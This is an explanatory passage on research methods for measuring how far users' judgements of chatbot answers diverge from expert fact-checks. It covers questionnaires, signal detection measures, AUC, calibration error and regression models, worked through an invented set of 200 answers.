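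The researchers then tested whether checking tools helped, but only with AI judges. With a short instruction to pick the better answer, GPT-4o agreed with the known result 63% of the time, and a system that added the fact-checking tool reached 81%. With longer instructions, which told it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tool and 80% with it. The longer instructions alone therefore improved agreement almost as much as the tool did. Tools helped much more with difficult programming problems, raising agreement from 38% to 72% even with the longer instructions, but gave mixed results in mathematics.

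The AI judges with tools did better than the human annotators, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same tools would help people. Krishna and colleagues tested an aid for human checkers that automatically highlighted the passages of the story most relevant to each clause. Accuracy was 92% with the highlights and 93% without them. The highlights made the first few clauses quicker to judge, but this advantage disappeared as the checkers got to know the story.

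AI models don't yet seem to be a safe replacement for the experts. Ren and colleagues tested six open models, without search tools, on the real conversations in their study. Gemma 3 27B caught the most hallucinations, 72% of them, but only 54% of the answers it flagged contained one. Stronger models with search should do better, and could suggest sources for the experts to examine.

### Wording the questions

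Participants must know whose need they are judging. The instructions could tell participants that they plan to visit the museum next Monday, or let them choose questions that matter to them. The table gives a possible set of questions and the corresponding expert finding for each.

| Judgement | Question | Response | Expert finding in the same unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How well does this answer serve your need? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) | None |
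| Truthfulness | How accurate do you think the statements in this answer are? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) | None |
| Chance of no error | How likely is it that this answer contains no factual error? | 0% to 100% | Whether the answer contained no error |
| Completeness | How fully does this answer cover what you need to know? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) | None |
| Share covered | What percentage of the points you need does this answer cover? | 0% to 100% | Key-point recall |

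The three five-point ratings let researchers compare helpfulness, truthfulness and completeness with each other. They are hard to compare with facts, because a 4 for truthfulness doesn't mean that 80% of the statements are true. The two percentages make that comparison possible. For example, if participants judge that the answers in a set have, on average, an 85% chance of being free of errors, researchers can compare that figure with the share of those answers in which the experts found no errors.

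The chance that an answer contains no errors falls quickly as it gets longer. If each of 20 independent statements has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A participant who enters 67% may therefore trust nearly everything in the answer. For long answers, it is also worth asking what percentage of the statements are true.

Each rating should have a separate "cannot tell" option. Without one, a person who thinks an answer is half right and a person who has no idea may both choose the middle rating. Participants who choose "cannot tell" should still give a percentage as their best guess, because otherwise the most cautious people would be left out of the comparison with the facts.

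Researchers should also report how often annotators choose a tie. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, 18% of the choices were ties. Annotators picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of cases when ties are excluded, but in only about 63% of all cases. They picked the less accurate answer in about 19% of all cases.

### Two new questionnaires

Researchers could use an existing questionnaire instead of writing their own questions. Two from 2026 come close to measuring perceived truthfulness. The first is *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* by Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), which has ten statements in five pairs. The pairs cover factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and whether the chatbot responds to correction. Each has a favourable statement, such as "The response was factually reliable", and an unfavourable one about the same quality. People respond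 from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the score for each pair is:

score = (response to favourable statement − response to unfavourable statement) / 4

The overall score is the average of the five pairs' scores and ranges from −1 to 1. The museum user would strongly agree that the reply was reliable and strongly disagree that the chatbot often invented things, which gives (2 − (−2)) / 4 = 1. This is the highest possible score for factual accuracy, even though the reply gave the wrong opening year.

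In October and November 2025, 193 people each used two of five chatbots and completed the scale after each one. They asked questions whose answers they knew or could check, as well as trick questions, such as one about the career of an invented chemist. Internal consistency, the degree to which responses to the ten statements rise and fall together, was 0.87 out of a possible 1, so the statements measure something in common. However, people who all miss the same errors can also give consistent responses. Müller and colleagues say they have not compared the scale with any objective measure of hallucination.

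Müller and colleagues describe how to test the scale. Users would rate at least 200 conversations, and experts would check the facts in the same conversations. The researchers predict a correlation of at least 0.40 between the scale and the share of correct facts, and say that the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.20.

Some statements are also hard to respond to after an ordinary conversation. Someone who noticed nothing false, for example, has no obvious answer to "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize." The scale suits a whole conversation better than a single answer. It has no questions about helpfulness or completeness.

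The second questionnaire, TAIGHA, measures trust in health advice from AI. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* by Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) describes its development. Five of the questionnaire's statements express trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five express distrust. The short version has two of each.

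Kopka and colleagues gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care, read advice from OpenAI's model o3, and chose again. The trust and distrust scales had internal consistencies of 0.94 and 0.93. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, the correlation between trust scores and switching to the advised choice was 0.35, compared with 0.24 for scores on an older questionnaire about automated systems in general.

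The correlation of 0.35 means that trust accounts for about 12% of the variation in who switched. Kopka and colleagues do not report whether people trusted the advice more when it was right, so TAIGHA, like the System Hallucination Scale, has not been tested against checked accuracy. It also measures willingness to rely on advice more than belief that each statement is true. A study could still borrow a technique from its validation and record a decision before and after the answer, to see whether people who gave high ratings also acted on the answer.

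### One group of raters or several

If the same person gives all the ratings, researchers can see when that person found an answer helpful but doubted its accuracy. If separate groups give them, researchers can compare only averages, which can hide such differences. But one person's ratings can influence each other. Krishna and colleagues hired new raters to give overall scores for the biomedical summaries because judging individual clauses might have biased the first group's overall scores.

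Researchers can combine the two designs. Most participants would answer all the questions, while three smaller groups would each rate only helpfulness, only truthfulness or only completeness. If the average ratings and the effects of planted errors are similar in both designs, asking all the questions together probably had little effect on the ratings.

Planted errors can also reveal a halo effect more directly than Hosking's mismatched answers do. If the researchers give the wrong name for the museum's architect, which is not on the experts' list of needed points, the answer's coverage stays the same, so its completeness rating should too. If that rating falls only among people who also rated truthfulness, the likely cause is that the form asked for both ratings. If it also falls among people who rated only completeness, the error seems to have lowered their opinion of the whole answer.

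Each participant should see the answers in a random order, so that growing suspicion or tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. The order of the three ratings should also vary between participants, and participants should give the percentages only after the ratings, because a question about errors may prompt people to look for some. These precautions work best for the first answer, because after it participants know what they will be asked. Comparing ratings of the first answer with later ones shows whether the questions changed how people read.

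The instructions should also tell participants whether they may look things up. Banning lookups means the study measures judgements from reading alone. If lookups are allowed, the researchers should record who searched and for how long, or randomly assign some participants to search.

### Asking again after disclosure

Participants should finish all their first ratings before they learn whether any answer is accurate and complete, because the first disclosure would change how they read the next answer. The researchers can then show each answer again with any false statement marked, the correct fact and its source beside it, and any missing point added. This is closer to what a user might discover than a single verdict on the whole answer. The researchers should also include some unaltered answers and tell participants that the experts found nothing wrong with them.

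Researchers should then ask participants whether the answer would still have met their need and, in a separate question, what they think of the chatbot. The wording should otherwise match the first round and, unlike Warren's second question, should not remind participants of the verdict.

People may change a rating just because they are reading the answer a second time. A randomly chosen control group should therefore rate the answers again without learning the truth. The effect of disclosure is the difference between this group's change in ratings and the change among participants who were told the truth. The control group should see the corrections afterward, so that nobody leaves the study believing that a wrong dose is correct or that an unsafe way to use bleach is safe.

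## How to calculate the gap

Once experts have checked the answers and users have judged them, each question about the gap needs its own calculation. The examples below use one invented set of 200 answers. Experts found no error in 140 and a false statement in the other 60. One user read each answer and said whether it was right.

| | Users accepted | Users rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 126 | 14 | 140 |
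| False answers | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| All answers | 168 | 32 | 200 |

### Belief compared with fact

The simplest measure is the signed gap:

gap between rating and fact = judged value − checked value

Users accepted 168 of the 200 answers, so perceived accuracy is 84%. Subtracting the checked accuracy of 70% gives a gap of 14 percentage points. The gap is positive when users accept more answers than are correct and negative when they accept fewer.

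Opposite mistakes cancel out in this figure. Users accepted 42 false answers and rejected 14 correct ones, so the gap is 28 out of 200, or 14%. If they had rejected 42 correct answers, the gap would be zero even though 84 of their 200 judgements were wrong. Researchers should therefore also report the false acceptance rate. Here, users accepted 42 of the 60 false answers, or 70%.

The signed gap also depends on how many answers are false. Suppose the same users accept correct and false answers at the same rates as before, but only 10 of the 200 answers are false. They would accept 171 correct answers and 7 false ones, so perceived accuracy would be 89% and checked accuracy 95%. The gap would be −6 points, and the users would look too sceptical even though they believed 70% of the false answers. A researcher who compared an old model with a more accurate new one could mistake the change in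 the gap for a change in the users.

To calculate the completeness gap, suppose users estimate that an answer covers 90% of what they need. The answer contains 5 of the 8 key points on the experts' list, so key-point recall is 62.5% and the gap is 27.5 percentage points. The accuracy of this figure depends on the list. If the experts decided that two of the missing points were unnecessary, recall would rise to 5/6 (about 83%) and the gap would shrink to about 7 percentage points.

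### Separating discrimination from a lean towards "true"

The users in the example judged 144 of the 200 answers correctly, or 72%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 70%. Suppose a second group accepts 102 of the correct answers and 18 of the false ones. They also make 144 correct judgements, but their false acceptance rate is 30%, compared with 70% for the first group.

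Signal detection theory can separate these two groups. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of how true it is. Correct answers seem truer on average, but some false answers seem truer than some correct ones. The reader accepts any answer that seems truer than some cut-off, called the criterion.

Two numbers describe the result. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and false answers, in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, shows where the cut-off lies compared with the midpoint between those averages:

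d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct answers that users accept, and F is the share of false answers they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.90) is 1.28. For the first group, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or 0.76, and c is −0.90.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 73% |
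| False answers accepted | 70% | 30% |
| Judgements that were right | 72% | 72% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Criterion, c | −0.90 | −0.04 |

A d′ of 0 means users can't tell correct answers from false ones, and a negative c means they lean towards "true". The second group is better at telling the answers apart and has almost no lean, but the percentage of right judgements doesn't show either difference. The sign of c reverses if researchers treat false answers as the thing to detect. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula.

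A strong lean towards "true" is sensible when most answers are right and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the first group moved its cut-off to the midpoint without getting any better at spotting errors, it would accept only 35% of the false answers, but it would also reject so many correct ones that its right judgements would fall from 72% to about 65%. The lean is much less sensible when accepting a false answer is more harmful than rejecting a correct one, as with a wrong dose of labetalol.

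People can also lean towards rejecting an AI's answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two measures to study how people respond to AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. It combines ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which is a clear lean towards rejecting the advice. This may be because people defend opinions they have formed themselves, whereas the museum user had no view on when the museum opened.

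Separating d′ from c also helps researchers choose a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, so a remedy for failing eyesight wouldn't help. For chatbots, a warning that only made users more suspicious would change c, while useful evidence next to the answer should raise d′.

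*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) addresses the same problem in a study of fake images. The analysts' training included 50 AI-generated images but only 7 real ones, which could have simply taught them to call more images fake, so the researchers calculated d′ and c before and after it. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment on news headlines in which accuracy was 72.7% without time pressure and 69.6% with it. The estimate of discrimination fell from 1.44 to 1.17, so hurried readers were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

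*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments, with 32,776 judgements in total. The percentage of right judgements and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, so they would usually rank results in the same order. But the same performance could sound poor as a percentage and substantially better than chance as sensitivity. The ranking is most likely to change when groups lean differently, as in the table above.

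### Small numbers and perfect scores

The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common when each person sees few answers. In the study design outlined earlier, each participant reads six unaltered answers and three with a false statement, so anyone who accepts all six unaltered answers has an H of 1.

A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total for each kind of answer. That participant's rates become 6.5/7 and 2.5/4, which give a d′ of 1.15. But someone who accepted all nine answers would have rates of 6.5/7 and 3.5/4, which give a d′ of 0.31, despite showing no sign of telling the two kinds apart.

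The correction can also matter with much more data, because d′ near a perfect score depends partly on how researchers handle the absence of errors. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-generated portrait, and its d′ was 5.50 without the correction and 3.41 with it. For GPT-5.5, which made some mistakes, the correction lowered d′ only from 2.49 to 2.42.

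A better approach for short experiments is to analyse all the judgements together. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to do this with a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between items. For chatbot answers, the model would be:

chance of accepting = Φ(−c + d′ × t + user + answer)

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. The value of t is ½ for a correct answer and −½ for a false one. The "user" term allows for some people being more trusting than others, and the "answer" term allows for some answers sounding more convincing than others. With both terms at zero, the first group's figures reproduce the acceptance rates of 0.90 and 0.70. The model estimates each person's tendencies partly from everyone else's data, so a perfect score needs no special correction.

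It also represents the uncertainty more accurately. In Zloteanu and Vuorre's example, 106 people judge 40 statements each, which gives 4,240 judgements. The 95% interval for d′ still runs from −0.35 to 0.38, because judgements by the same person or of the same statement aren't independent.

Rare errors make this problem worse. Even if all 200 judgements in the invented example were independent, the 95% interval for d′ would run from about 0.3 to 1.2. If only 10 of them were of false answers and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.6, which is too wide to show that users can spot errors at all.

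The calculation also needs a rule for "cannot tell" responses. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people judged whether their teammates were humans or AI, reported "not sure" responses separately. This is transparent, but it can make people look more discerning if they answer "not sure" in the hardest cases. The best-guess percentages in the design above avoid this problem.

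### Confidence instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no judgement records the same result for a user who is barely convinced and one who is certain. Suppose that for each of the 200 judgements, users also gave a percentage for how likely the answer was to be right, and that the judgements fall into three groups. Users accepted the answers in the first two groups and rejected those in the third.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | False | Share correct | Difference in points |
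|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 95% | 96 | 24 | 80% | +15 |
| Medium | 48 | 70% | 30 | 18 | 62.5% | +7.5 |
| Low | 32 | 30% | 14 | 18 | 43.75% | −13.75 |

AUC measures discrimination by comparing every correct answer with every false one:

AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

There are 140 × 60, or 8,400, pairs of one correct and one false answer. A correct answer wins a pair if it has the higher confidence, and a tie counts as half a win. If all answers in a group have the same confidence, each of the 96 correct answers with high confidence beats 36 false ones and ties with 24, for 48 wins. Each of the 30 with medium confidence beats 18 and ties with 18, for 27 wins. Each of the 14 with low confidence ties with 18, for 9 wins. The total is 5,544 wins, so AUC is 5,544 / 8,400, or 0.66.

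The half-credit for ties matters when there are few confidence levels. Steyvers and colleagues, who used AUC to measure how well people judged a model's answers, give a formula that counts only outright wins. Giving ties no credit makes little difference if they are rare, but here it would give an AUC of 0.48, apparently worse than chance.

AUC also tends to be too low when users can choose from only a few confidence levels. With only "accept" and "reject", the same users would have an AUC of 0.60. Stanislaw and Todorov estimate AUC from d′ with the formula Φ(d′/√2), which gives 0.70 for a d′ of 0.76. The estimate assumes that impressions of correct and false answers follow bell curves with the same spread, an assumption researchers can't test with yes-or-no judgements alone.

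AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so it would stay the same if every user were 20 points more confident. To compare confidence with fact, researchers can use expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |average confidenceₘ − share correctₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. In the example, ECE is 0.60 × 15 + 0.24 × 7.5 + 0.16 × 13.75, or 13.0 points. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each group's gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence add up instead of cancelling out. They partly cancel in the overall average confidence, which is 78.6%, only 8.6 points above the share correct. This 8.6-point difference is smaller than the 14-point gap in acceptance because an acceptance counts as complete belief even when a user is only 70% sure.

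ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With all 200 answers in one group, it would be 8.6 points. Pooling people can also hide mistakes, since one person's overconfidence can offset another's underconfidence within a group. Steyvers and colleagues calculated AUC for each participant but ECE only for whole groups of participants, because each person had given too few judgements.

A user who assigned every answer in the example a 70% chance of being right would have perfect calibration, with an ECE of 0, but no discrimination, with an AUC of 0.5.

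### The effect of an error on each rating

The gap between ratings needs a different calculation, because helpfulness has no checked value. One approach is to ask whether a false statement lowers truthfulness ratings more than helpfulness ratings. Suppose that users also rated the 200 answers from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| | Correct answers | False answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
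| Truthfulness | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The gap in response to an error is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 points. A regression can estimate this gap and its uncertainty:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × error + b₂ × truth + b₃ × (error × truth) + user + answer + noise

Each user contributes two rows of data per answer. "Error" is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a correct one, and "truth" is 1 for a truthfulness rating and 0 for a helpfulness rating. The averages in the table give b₀ = 4.4, b₁ = −0.1, b₂ = −0.1 and b₃ = −0.3. The interaction, b₃, is the extra effect that an error has on truthfulness ratings compared with helpfulness ratings.

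The terms "user" and "answer" are random effects, which allow for generous raters and for answers that everyone likes. Without them, the regression would treat 12 ratings from one person as if they came from 12 people, and b₃ would look more certain than it is. People also differ in how strongly they react to errors, so the model should let b₁, b₂ and b₃ vary between users if each user rated enough answers. If each question has both an unaltered answer and one with a planted error, another random effect for the question accounts for what the two versions share.

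Most users in the example didn't notice the errors, so average truthfulness and helpfulness ratings both fell only slightly. If the 30% who rejected the false answers account for the whole change, their truthfulness ratings fell by about 1.3 points and their helpfulness ratings by about 0.3. The small drop in average helpfulness would then mainly reflect how few people saw the error. Ratings collected after telling users about the error would measure how much they mind it.

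### When to use an ordinal model

The regression above treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. But ratings only show the order of opinions, and a user may need much more persuading to give a 5 than to give a 3. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) warn that treating such ratings as ordinary numbers can lead to serious inference errors.

Ceiling effects can produce an interaction in the regression even when an error affects users' underlying opinions of helpfulness and truthfulness equally. Suppose an error lowers both opinions by half a standard deviation, and correct answers average about 4.8 for helpfulness and 4.3 for truthfulness. Many users think so highly of a correct answer's helpfulness that they would still give it a 5 after their opinion fell by that much. If opinions are normally distributed and the cut-offs between ratings are evenly spaced, average helpfulness would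 fall by only 0.2 points and average truthfulness by 0.4, so the estimated interaction would be 0.2 points.

An ordinal model estimates the cut-offs from the data instead of assuming that the ratings are evenly spaced:

chance of a rating of k or lower = Φ(cut-off for k − opinion)

"Opinion" has the same terms as the regression, except that the cut-offs replace b₀ and the bell curve replaces the noise. Users may be stricter about giving a 5 for truth than for helpfulness, so each quality should have its own cut-offs. These absorb b₂, but b₃ still shows whether errors affect one opinion more than the other.

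Huang's regression of caregivers' satisfaction used a similar model, which assumes that each quality has the same odds ratio at every point on the satisfaction scale. Of the eight qualities, only thoroughness violated this assumption in Huang's test, so its odds ratio of 2.15 averages over effects that differ along the scale.

An ordinal model matters most when ratings cluster near one end of the scale, or when the groups use the scale differently. An ordinary regression is easier to explain and may give much the same answer when ratings are well spread out. But Liddell and Kruschke say in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that there is no sure way to tell from an ordinary analysis when it has gone wrong. Researchers can report averages for readability and use an ordinal model to test whether the interaction is still present. Neither model can recover differences between users who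 all gave a 5.

### Noise and the halo effect

Researchers also use the correlation between two ratings to judge whether people treat them as separate qualities. Careless or changeable ratings weaken this correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a rating that would appear again if researchers repeated the measurement, and the usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first rating × reliability of second rating)

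If helpfulness and truthfulness have an observed correlation of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.50/√(0.80 × 0.50), or 0.79. The two ratings may therefore reflect nearly the same judgement, with measurement noise making them look more distinct than they are.

Noise affects the gap for a single answer even more. If both ratings have the same spread, the reliability of the difference between them is:

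reliability of the difference = (average reliability − observed correlation) / (1 − observed correlation)

The reliability of the gaps here is (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.30, so 70% of the variation in them is noise. A developer who used one user's ratings to find the answers with the widest gaps would mostly find chance differences. Averaging ratings from several users would make the gaps more reliable.

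A halo effect makes two judgements look more alike than they are. If a user's good mood raises both ratings, the noise in one is related to the noise in the other, but the correction assumes they are unrelated. The corrected correlation can then come out above 1, the highest possible value. The HelpSteer2 figures discussed earlier give 0.94/0.92, or 1.02, although slightly wrong reliability figures could also explain this.

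Researchers can remove this shared noise by correlating one group's average helpfulness ratings with another group's average truthfulness ratings. This would not remove a halo effect that comes from the answer itself, such as a confident tone that impresses everyone.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Result in the example | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
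| Do users believe too much overall? | Signed gap in accuracy | +14 points | Opposite mistakes cancel out, and the gap changes with the share of false answers |
| How often do users believe a wrong answer? | False acceptance rate | 70% | A user who rejects everything scores a perfect 0% |
| Do users overestimate coverage? | Signed gap in completeness | +27.5 points | The experts' list may be too long or too short |
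| Can users tell right answers from wrong ones? | Sensitivity, d′ | 0.76 | Rare errors make it very uncertain, and perfect scores make it depend on the correction |
| Do users lean towards "true"? | Criterion, c | −0.90 | The lean may be sensible if most answers are right |
| Are users more confident in right answers? | AUC | 0.66 | It ignores overconfidence, and a scale with few levels lowers it |
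| Does confidence match the share of right answers? | Expected calibration error | 13 points | It hides the direction of the error, and a user who can't tell answers apart can score 0 |
| Do errors lower truthfulness more than helpfulness? | Interaction, b₃ | −0.3 points | A ceiling effect can create or hide a difference |
| Are two ratings separate judgements? | Corrected correlation | 0.79 | A halo effect raises it, and wrong reliability figures distort it |
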